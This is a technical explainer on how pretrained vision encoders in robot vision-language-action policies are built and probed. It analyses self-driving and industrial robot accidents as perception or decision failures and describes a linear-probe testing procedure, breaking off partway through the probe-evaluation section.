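# Checking what a robot's pretrained vision encoder represents before deployment

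## What is a pretrained vision encoder, and what does it mean for one to represent something?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns a camera image or a video into lists of numbers, called features, that the rest of a system uses. A pretrained encoder is one that another team has already trained, usually on millions or billions of images or clips from the internet. Robot developers reuse these networks because robot data is scarce and slow to collect.

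A pretrained encoder is convenient, but nobody trained it to register a hand beside a gripper or a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove. Its output, called features, is a grid of unlabelled numbers that an engineer can't check by eye. Saying that the encoder "represents" a hand or a pan handle can mean several different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the features are produced and used.

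### From camera frame to motor

A robot's policy is the software that turns observations and instructions into movements. Many general-purpose robots now use a kind of policy called a vision-language-action model (VLA), which consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a part that generates actions. One example is Physical Intelligence's π0.7, and the paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow a camera frame all the way through the model.

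The model takes up to four camera images (front, both wrists, sometimes the rear) and resizes each to 448 by 448 pixels. An encoder with 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, then processes them. The encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into small square patches and computes one vector of features per patch. Each vector also draws on information from other patches, so the vector for a fingertip can reflect the wrist next to it. At 224 by 224 pixels, the size *ALPS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to compare encoders, patches 16 pixels wide give a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 vectors. In the widely used encoder SigLIP, each vector holds 1,152 numbers, according to *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026).

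Next, a projector, usually a small network, converts the features into the language model's input format. Some detail can be lost at this stage. For example, the navigation model in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) averages each two-by-two block of patches into one vector after its projector, so a fingertip that filled one patch would contribute only a quarter of that vector.

The language model processes these visual vectors together with the instruction and the robot's joint positions. In π0.7, an "action expert" of 860 million parameters then takes the language model's internal activations as input and produces 50 future steps of movement. It uses a technique called flow matching, starting from random numbers and refining them in five passes. A simple controller drives the joints towards the resulting targets. Most of the robots run at 50 steps a second and carry out 15 or 25 steps before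 the next round of inference, so the model receives new images only every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Training also allows for up to 240 milliseconds of computing delay. Even with a very good encoder, a hand that appears just after a frame could therefore, in the worst case, have no effect on the arm for nearly three quarters of a second.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in π0.5 (an earlier Physical Intelligence model) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives information about the scene only through the output of the vision-language part. If the encoder discards a visual detail, later parts of the model cannot recover it from that frame.

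### What each kind of training rewards

Training adjusts an encoder until it does well on some objective. The features tend to retain information that helps with that objective, while other information may be retained by accident or lost.

CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with captions. A second network encodes the text, and training moves the encodings of matching pictures and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption out of a batch, while SigLIP scores each pair separately, using a sigmoid-based loss in place of CLIP's softmax (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). Captions name things, so this objective rewards telling a knife from a spoon. They seldom include details such as the knife pointing left or lying four centimetres from the table's edge, so training does little to make the encoder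 keep them.

Meta's DINO models learn from images without captions. During training, two copies of a network receive different crops of the same picture, with altered colours and blur, and one copy learns to match the other's output. This self-supervised training encourages the network to represent what stays constant across the crops, such as the shapes and parts of objects, and to discard lighting and colour cast. Some crops are also mirrored, which weakens the incentive to distinguish left from right. The training does not link the features to words, so a robot that takes instructions needs another source for that link.

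Video prediction, the method behind Meta's V-JEPA, hides parts of a clip and trains the network to predict their features from the rest. Because the network predicts features instead of pixels, it can ignore details like the exact flicker of leaves. Information about motion helps with the prediction, as does the fact that objects persist when something passes in front of them. Rare, abrupt events probably have little effect on training, since they add little to the average error.

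R3M, which Nair and colleagues built in 2022, learned from about five million frames of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. It was trained to give similar features to frames close in time, to match clips with descriptions of what the person is doing, and to avoid activating features unnecessarily. Its designers wanted a compact encoding that leaves out irrelevant details, such as backgrounds. For a robot arm at a workbench, a person who walks up behind the bench is part of the background. A later encoder, VC-1, also learned largely from first-person video, but through masked autoencoding, which hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. This rewards keeping visible detail whether or not it matters to a task. In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues compared VC-1 with R3M,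 CLIP and others on 17 simulated robot tasks and found that no encoder was best on all of them.

Liu and colleagues froze fifteen public encoders and trained a small network on each to estimate where objects lay in simulated tabletop scenes. CLIP's position error was 27 per cent higher than DINOv3's, and SigLIP 2's was 34 per cent higher. V-JEPA 2, a much larger network, had an error 14 per cent lower than DINOv3's. The encoders that gave the best pixel reconstructions, including VC-1, gave middling results at best for current positions, so keeping visual detail does not make an object's location easy to extract. The differences between encoders fit what their training objectives would suggest, but the encoders also differ in training data and design, and the comparison can't separate those causes.

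### Which encoders robots use, frozen or fine-tuned

Despite those results, image-text encoders dominate in VLAs because they come already connected to a language model. π0.5 uses SigLIP, and π0.7 starts from the encoder in Google's Gemma 3. NVIDIA's model card for *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* lists SigLIP 2. The model in *DM0* (2026) pairs the language model Qwen3 with Perception Encoder, another family whose core model learned from images and text. OpenVLA, an older open model, runs SigLIP and DINOv2 side by side; *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) describes SigLIP as semantic and DINOv2 as geometric. Smaller policies without a large language model have more freedom in their choice of encoder, and the one in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) uses a small DINOv2.

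The design is still changing. In November 2026 NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, which *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presents alongside the company's work on "world action models". A single network in GR00T 2 predicts future images and robot actions together, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Google DeepMind's newest robot model, announced a day later in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), is still a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

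Developers can freeze an encoder, leaving it as released and training only the parts after it on robot data, or fine-tune it on that data, which changes its features. Current recipes vary more than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe VLA encoders as typically frozen or only lightly fine-tuned. NVIDIA's published fine-tuning command for GR00T N1.7 trains the vision encoder, the projector and the action generator, and freezes the language model. *DiffGR00T* (2026) starts from the same model but freezes the whole vision-language part and trains only the action generator. Physical Intelligence trains the vision-language part of π0.7 on robot actions in a text-like code, but blocks the error signal from the action expert.

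Developers are tempted to fine-tune an encoder because doing so can raise a robot's success rate. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026), the same DINOv3 encoder gave a success rate of 32.6 per cent when frozen and 55.6 per cent when fine-tuned. Two robots that both run "GR00T N1.7" may therefore have different encoders, and a test of the public download covers only a robot whose developers did not change it.

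### Three senses of "represents"

Suppose the wrist camera on a robot arm shows a person's fingers a few centimetres from the closing gripper. Let *x* be the image, *z* the features the encoder computes from it, and *y* a label that is 1 if a hand is near the gripper and 0 if not. Saying that the encoder represents the hand can mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the features *z* differ systematically between scenes with and without the hand, so *z* would improve a guess about *y*. Raw pixels also meet this condition, so meeting it isn't enough to show that an encoder represents hands. But the condition is necessary, because if *z* is the same with and without the hand, no later stage can tell the two apart from that image.

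A stronger claim is that a simple method can read the information out. The usual choice is a linear probe, which looks for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·z + b* is positive when the hand is there and negative when it isn't, including on images not used to choose the weights. The method should be simple because a sufficiently powerful classifier could detect the hand from raw pixels, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the encoder. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call linear readability a decent heuristic for whether a later part of the system could easily use the information, and note that some researchers consider it too permissive and others too strict.

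Readability also depends on how the tester condenses the features. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tried to read from a model's vision encoder which of a truck's two indicator lights was on. When they averaged the features across all patches, the probe did little better than guessing. When they averaged the left and right halves of the same images separately, using the same encoder, the probe reached about 85 per cent for one model at five metres, on a scale where guessing scores 0. For this reason, the researchers use "not encoded" to mean only "not linearly encoded".

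The third claim is that the policy uses the information, meaning that the arm moves differently because of it. A probe can't establish this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. Testing for use requires an intervention. For example, if the gripper stops when a hand is in the frame, one can replace that frame's features with features from an otherwise identical frame without the hand and see whether the gripper now closes. If the gripper behaves the same either way, the policy wasn't using the information about the hand, however accurately a probe could detect it.

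That outcome is quite likely for a hand. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, as Li and colleagues explain, so training rewards them for reproducing what the robot did under a human operator's control. If no one put a hand near the gripper during the demonstrations, training never rewarded stopping for one, no matter how much information about hands the encoder contained.

Philosophers tend to reserve "representation" for something close to this third sense, with a further condition. Geiger and colleagues, following earlier work by Harding, require that an internal state carry information about a property, that the system use that information for its task, and that the state can misrepresent the property. The last condition is useful in practice. If an empty rubber glove on the bench puts the network into its "hand" state and the arm halts, the mistake is good evidence that the state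 stands for hands and that the policy acts on it.

None of the three claims is about reliability. A policy might use information about the hand in nine scenes out of ten and close the gripper on the fingers in the tenth.

### Perceptual and cognitive failure

When a robot closes its gripper on a hand, the accident alone doesn't show which part of the system failed. Theodoridis and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of failure in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In a perceptual failure, the information needed for the right answer cannot be read linearly from the model's internal features. In a cognitive failure, the information can be read this way, but the model still answers wrongly. They found clear cases of cognitive failure. For example, when shown a truck five metres away, InternVL3.5 was close to chance at saying which indicator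 was on, while a linear probe on its last layer was almost perfect.

The terms "perceptual failure" and "cognitive failure" also apply to robots if we count wrong actions as well as wrong answers. Both kinds of failure can injure someone, but they need different repairs. To fix a perceptual failure, engineers need a better encoder, a sharper image or a different camera position, while to fix a cognitive failure, they need to change how the policy learns to use features it already has.

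Theodoridis and colleagues diagnose perceptual failure at the model's last layer, so the information may have been lost in the encoder, the projector or the language model. Locating the loss requires probes at each stage. Their diagnosis also relies on the fact that a language model applies only a linear step between its last layer and the next word, so information that isn't linearly readable at that layer can't affect the answer. This isn't true of a VLA. The action expert in π0.7 is a large nonlinear network with access to activations throughout the language model, so it might extract information that a linear probe misses. A failed probe is still a reason to suspect that a robot can't perceive something, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for a chatbot.

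### When something else stops the arm

Many industrial machines also have a much cruder way to detect people. A safety laser scanner sweeps an infrared beam across a flat zone and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts. Neither device recognises objects, but if something enters the zone or breaks a beam, a circuit separate from the policy slows or stops the machine. The device also triggers a stop if it detects a fault in itself. A device is "safety-rated" if its maker has shown, to a published standard, that it rarely fails dangerously.

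Where such a device covers the whole danger zone, the arm stops even if the encoder misses a hand, and the result is a dropped part or a lost minute. Without the device, the same miss can break fingers. The encoder is then part of a safety function, meaning one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, so the developer needs different evidence about it.

Scanners also leave gaps. One mounted at ankle height can miss a person leaning in from above, and a light curtain can't detect whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife. Some tasks, such as handing a tool to a colleague, require a person to be inside the zone. Homes are even harder to protect. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, and rooms like these have no fixed boundary along which to mount a light curtain. Without another protective sensor, a robot working there can detect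 a hand before contact only with its cameras.

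## What do field incidents show about perception failures?

Most public evidence about perception failures near people comes from self-driving cars. A driverless taxi is a robot with cameras and learned software, and US regulators require its operator to report crashes and safety defects. Investigators have reconstructed the timeline of a few of these failures to within a fraction of a second. Comparable accounts of accidents with factory arms or household robots are hard to find.

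Unlike a robot arm controlled by a VLA, the cars carry radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) as well as cameras, and their software has usually passed explicit labels such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle" from one stage to the next. Those labels help investigators work out where in the system a failure happened. Sometimes a person or object is out of the sensors' view. Sometimes it is in view, but the software doesn't recognise it or keeps changing its label or position. Sometimes the software recognises it and the machine continues anyway.

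Accident reports rarely name the vision encoder, and none of those discussed here does. The Uber and Cruise accidents also happened years before SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 appeared in 2025, so they can't show how a current encoder would have performed. But they show how a machine can have a good deal of information about a person and still hit them.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

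On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave the NTSB the car's recorded data.

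The car, a modified Volvo, had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and recorded no sensor fault during the trip. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software kept detecting her until the crash but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
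| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but already partly in the car's lane |
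| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The changing labels disrupted the next stage, which predicted each object's movement from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its label. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software also discarded its recent positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. Even the right label might not have been enough to predict her path, because the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure their speed.

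The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the car to sound an alert and slow gradually in that situation, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact, and it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

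Those limits allow a rough estimate of the effect of the unstable labels. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The car was travelling at 20 metres per second, so it needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring brake lag. When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

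The cameras were a weaker source of information than the radar. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car is about 38 metres away. If the recording accurately shows what the software received, a system relying on that camera could not have stopped in time under the same limits, however good its encoder. The NTSB's investigators visited the site at the same time of day and found that people could see considerably further than footage from the car's separate dashboard camera suggested.

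The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and traced several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

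Afterwards Uber changed its software to keep an object's recent positions when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is Uber's own estimate for a case its engineers had already studied, so it is little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash without exposing the problem.

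### A collision on the wrong side of the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about six metres with her underneath. Cruise paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and filed their findings with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

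The Cruise car's perception worked well until the Nissan struck the woman. Its lidar detected her 38 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The software labelled her correctly and tracked her across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But when planning the Cruise car's route, it checked only whether either of them would enter that route, not what might happen if they hit each other.

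Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the Cruise car's software was labelling her only intermittently. A person tumbling over a car's bonnet and roof probably resembles very little in a training set of people on foot. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It then braked on a cruder signal, the detection of something in the space ahead, but by then braking slowed the car by only half a mile an hour. To miss her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

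As for the dragging, Exponent found that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The car's sensors registered the collision, and the software used the tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which side of the car had made contact. In the last moments before the collision, the lidars involved detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the tracked position was wrong and the software recorded a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map, so the car moved off again and reached 7.7 miles an hour.

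Throughout this movement, the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the left wide-angle camera. The software detected the legs briefly but neither labelled nor tracked them. A monitor for mechanical faults eventually stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others.

Exponent specifically did not blame the flickering label for the dragging. The error in the pedestrian's position affected the car's response, but losing the label "pedestrian" did not, because Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. A test of whether the car's vision could tell people from other things would have missed the position error.

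Outsiders can check only part of the account because Exponent's report is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes in an analysis of the accident based on these documents. The redactions cover most of the description of how the car's sensing worked, including nearly everything that would identify the networks involved.

### Hazards that Waymo's cars detected and drove past

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has issued several recalls since 2024. It owns the cars and updates them remotely, so in a recall it usually files a formal notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and changes the software or where the cars may drive. The notices give Waymo's own explanation of what went wrong.

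In June 2024 Waymo recalled 672 cars after one of them hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The company told NHTSA that its software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The car had detected the pole but badly underestimated the damage a collision would cause. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Its description of the defect doesn't make clear whether the cars missed the barriers or misjudged them.

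The school-bus cases are better documented. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The software had a feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, which had not previously caused this behaviour. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off. Testing only whether the cars could detect a bus or its stop arm would not have revealed the problem.

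Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. In an email to Waymo a week later, NHTSA referred to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, alone had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In its first investigation, NHTSA had already reasoned that earlier incidents were likely, given that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

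The problem continued after the update. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software's confidence was evidently low enough to trigger a request for help, but the human check meant to catch its mistakes failed.

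On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that most of the known violations happened after the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo's original diagnosis may have been correct for the cases the company examined, but it evidently did not cover every way a car could pass a bus.

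In a simpler case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This reduces the danger but doesn't improve how the car responds to the water it detects.

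### Closed lanes, a hidden officer and a hidden child

Waymo's incidents in construction zones are harder to classify. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The company told NHTSA that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

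The two explanations need different fixes. A car that mistakes a row of cones for an open lane needs better perception, but if it detects the cones and drives between them to avoid something else, its priorities need changing. Waymo changed both in the same update, and also made the cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. All of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software by the end of June.

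It did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. In one, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, and in November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars while it worked on a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

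Another recall on the same day concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would assume that the officer was still there. The short public description doesn't reveal whether Waymo's software lost track of the officer, dropped the instruction or treated the interruption as a new signal.

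Sometimes none of a car's sensors has a line of sight to a hazard. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and said at the time that the car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles an hour before contact. Better recognition can't reveal a child hidden behind an SUV, but a car can recognise a school street at drop-off time, with children about and parked vehicles blocking the view, and slow down in advance. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the incident, and it is still unclear whether this car should have been going more slowly.

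These incidents occurred over a great deal of driving. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recalls are consistent with that figure, because a system can have a good average record and still fail repeatedly in one kind of scene.

### Robots off the road

The best-known industrial case, also one of the least documented, occurred in November 2023, when a robot killed a man in his forties at a pepper sorting and packing plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea. The news agency Yonhap, citing police, reported that the man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run that had already been delayed two days by problems with that sensor. The arm, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

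News reports around the world said the robot had mistaken the man for a box, but they don't mention any system for detecting people. The robot may have handled him as it would a box without being able to tell the two apart. A palletising robot may need only a signal that something has arrived at the pick-up point. If this one worked that way, it had no representation of a person to get wrong, and the failure was letting it move while he was within reach.

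Publicly known cases with humanoid robots provide even less evidence about perception failures. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims. Even if a court accepts them, they are about the robots' force and don't describe what the robots perceived. Information about collisions between pavement delivery robots and pedestrians comes mostly from bystanders' videos and company statements, which can't establish what the sensors detected or how the software interpreted it.

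US workplace records cover many more injuries in much less detail. Larry Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched federal records for deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017 and found 41. Stationary robots were involved in 83 per cent of them. In 78 per cent of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, in many cases during maintenance on the robot. Sanders and colleagues later found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

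In the typical fatal case, a worker has entered an area that a fence or light curtain normally keeps empty, and the robot has started to move. Conventional industrial arms usually can't perceive people, so their safety depends on keeping people out or cutting the power before anyone goes in. Better vision would not have been the obvious remedy for most of these deaths. Because the records cover machines that work behind barriers, they can't be used to estimate how often a camera-based robot would miss someone. There are almost no injury records for robots that share a kitchen or an aisle with people.

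### Where the cases failed

| Where the failure lay | Cases | Basis for placing them there |
|---|---|---|
| Out of view | Child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Company's report to NHTSA; investigations still open |
| Out of view for a moment | Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Press account of Waymo's recall |
| Not recognised | Ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, 2026 | Waymo's statement |
| Recognised unstably | Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Logged labels, examined by the NTSB |
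| Recognised unstably, then wrongly located | Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Logged data, examined by a consultancy that Cruise hired |
| Recognised, not acted on correctly | Utility pole, 2024; school buses, autumn 2025; flooded road, 2026 | Waymo's statements |
| Unclear | Gates and chains; Bay Area cones; school buses after the 2025 fix; South Korean plant | Cause missing, ambiguous or known only from the press |

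Only one row of the table contains hazards that a car didn't recognise, and it relies on a single phrase from the manufacturer. In most of the cases with a usable explanation, the software detected the person or hazard in some form but then failed to retain that information or act on it correctly. Checking only whether an encoder can distinguish a person, a bus or a pole would therefore have missed several of the failures in the table. Finding out whether robot policies ignore information in the same way requires laboratory experiments.

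The table can't show how common each failure is, because incidents become public for reasons that have little to do with perception. School buses in Austin carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district could document violations that otherwise only Waymo might have known about. Nobody photographs a home robot that fails to detect a toddler but happens to turn away. Companies may also find it easier to admit that their software's priorities were wrong, which they can change in a week, than that it could not detect a hazard.

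Sorting these accidents into perceptual and cognitive failures would also require the network's internal features. The NTSB had the labels from Uber's software, which several processing stages had produced. The published record is consistent with two possibilities. The features computed from the lidar or camera data might have contained a clear pattern for "person pushing a bicycle", which a classifier with no such category then forced into "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Or the features might have been as unstable as the labels.

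### What the reports leave out

Recall notices are a poor source for the causes of failures. In its notices on school buses, flooding and construction zones, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty on NHTSA's form, although it gave some reasons elsewhere on the form. Waymo also didn't report in those notices which sensor detected the hazard, how confident the software was or how the signal changed over time. NHTSA can ask for such data during an investigation, but much of what companies send it remains confidential.

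Even less information is available about robots that don't drive on roads. Employers' injury reports focus on the worker, the injury and the task. They cover only severe outcomes, such as amputations and hospital admissions, so they leave out near misses such as a gripper closing a centimetre from someone's hand. Registers of commercial robot incidents, such as The Machine Record, are meant to fill this gap, but they depend on what others publish. The Machine Record's entry on the school-bus inquiry, for example, is based on three press articles and doesn't link to any document from the regulator.

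To learn whether an encoder contributed to an accident, an investigator would need to know which encoder and version the robot ran and whether the developer had fine-tuned it. The robot would also need to have saved the camera frames from the seconds before the accident, at the resolution the network received. With those frames and an exact copy of the network, anyone can recompute the features and test whether they represented the person involved. Records of the motor commands and of any stop by a separate safety device would show how the robot responded. To judge how serious a failure is, regulators would also need to know how many hours similar robots have spent near people and how many near misses occurred in that time.

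These records matter more for a robot with a VLA than they did for Uber's car. The NTSB could build its timeline because the car's software logged a label for Herzberg each time its classification of her changed. A policy that maps images directly to movements doesn't have to produce such labels. If an arm run by a model like π0.7 closed on someone's fingers, its ordinary logs might contain only video and joint positions, and investigators would have to work out from the features whether the model had represented the hand at all.

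## How can developers test what an encoder represents?

Before a robot works near people, a developer can use a linear probe to test whether a hand can be detected from a model's features. Probes take little compute to train, but their accuracy is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which images, layer and patches they used. Theodoridis and colleagues describe these choices in detail in their study of whether driving models can tell a truck's left indicator from its right, and most of their procedure also applies to a robot's camera.

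### Training a linear probe

The developer first picks a question with a definite answer, such as "Is a hand within ten centimetres of the gripper?", which anyone who knows the scene can answer. "Is this scene dangerous?" is unsuitable because labellers will disagree.

The next step is to build a counterfactual image set, in which the images are identical except for that fact. In ordinary photographs, hands appear with sleeves, mugs and faces, and a probe could use any of these instead of the hand. Theodoridis and colleagues made their images in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could render the same street with and without a pedestrian. For most facts they produced 500 images per answer at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 metres, across ten simulated towns and varied weather. They left sunset scenes out of the truck images because a lit indicator can be very hard to see in them.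 Developers can learn little from an encoder's failure on an image if a person can't find the answer in it either.

Matched images of real scenes are harder to make. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used an image generator to remove one kind of object from everyday photographs. An automatic check passed 2,504 of the edited pairs, but human inspectors rejected 903 of those, mostly because part of the object was still there. Editing can also leave faint traces that a probe might learn to detect. Passing both versions of each image through the generator would reduce that risk. A developer with a fixed camera can avoid editing by photographing the bench with and without a dummy hand.

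The developer then runs the images through the encoder at the resolution the robot uses. A fingertip 20 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel frame shrinks to about five pixels when the frame is resized to 448 pixels wide. The developer records the features at a specified layer, ideally one whose output the rest of the robot receives. More than one layer may qualify. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL, for example, passes features to its language model from layers 6, 12 and 18 of its 24-layer encoder, as well as from the last layer. InternVL3.5's encoder computes a vector summarising the whole image, but the model discards it before the projector, so a probe trained on that vector would test information the language model never receives.

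The developer usually pools the patch vectors, meaning that they combine them into a single vector *z*. Theodoridis and colleagues then standardise each feature by subtracting its mean *μ* over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation *σ*. The probe then applies its weights *w* and constant *b*:

*score = w · (z − μ)/σ + b*

A positive score means yes. If a question has more than two possible answers, each answer has its own weights and constant, and the one with the highest score is chosen.

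The test images must come from places that do not appear in the probe's training images. Theodoridis and colleagues trained each two-way probe on 800 images, but a two-way probe on a SigLIP vector has 1,152 weights. With more weights than images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training images is not evidence that the encoder represents a fact. For most facts, the researchers trained on eight towns, used a ninth to choose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and tested on a tenth. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. For a household robot, the equivalent would be testing on images from kitchens that contributed no training images.

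Raw accuracy also depends on how easy the question is to guess. Chance-corrected accuracy removes this effect:

*chance-corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)*

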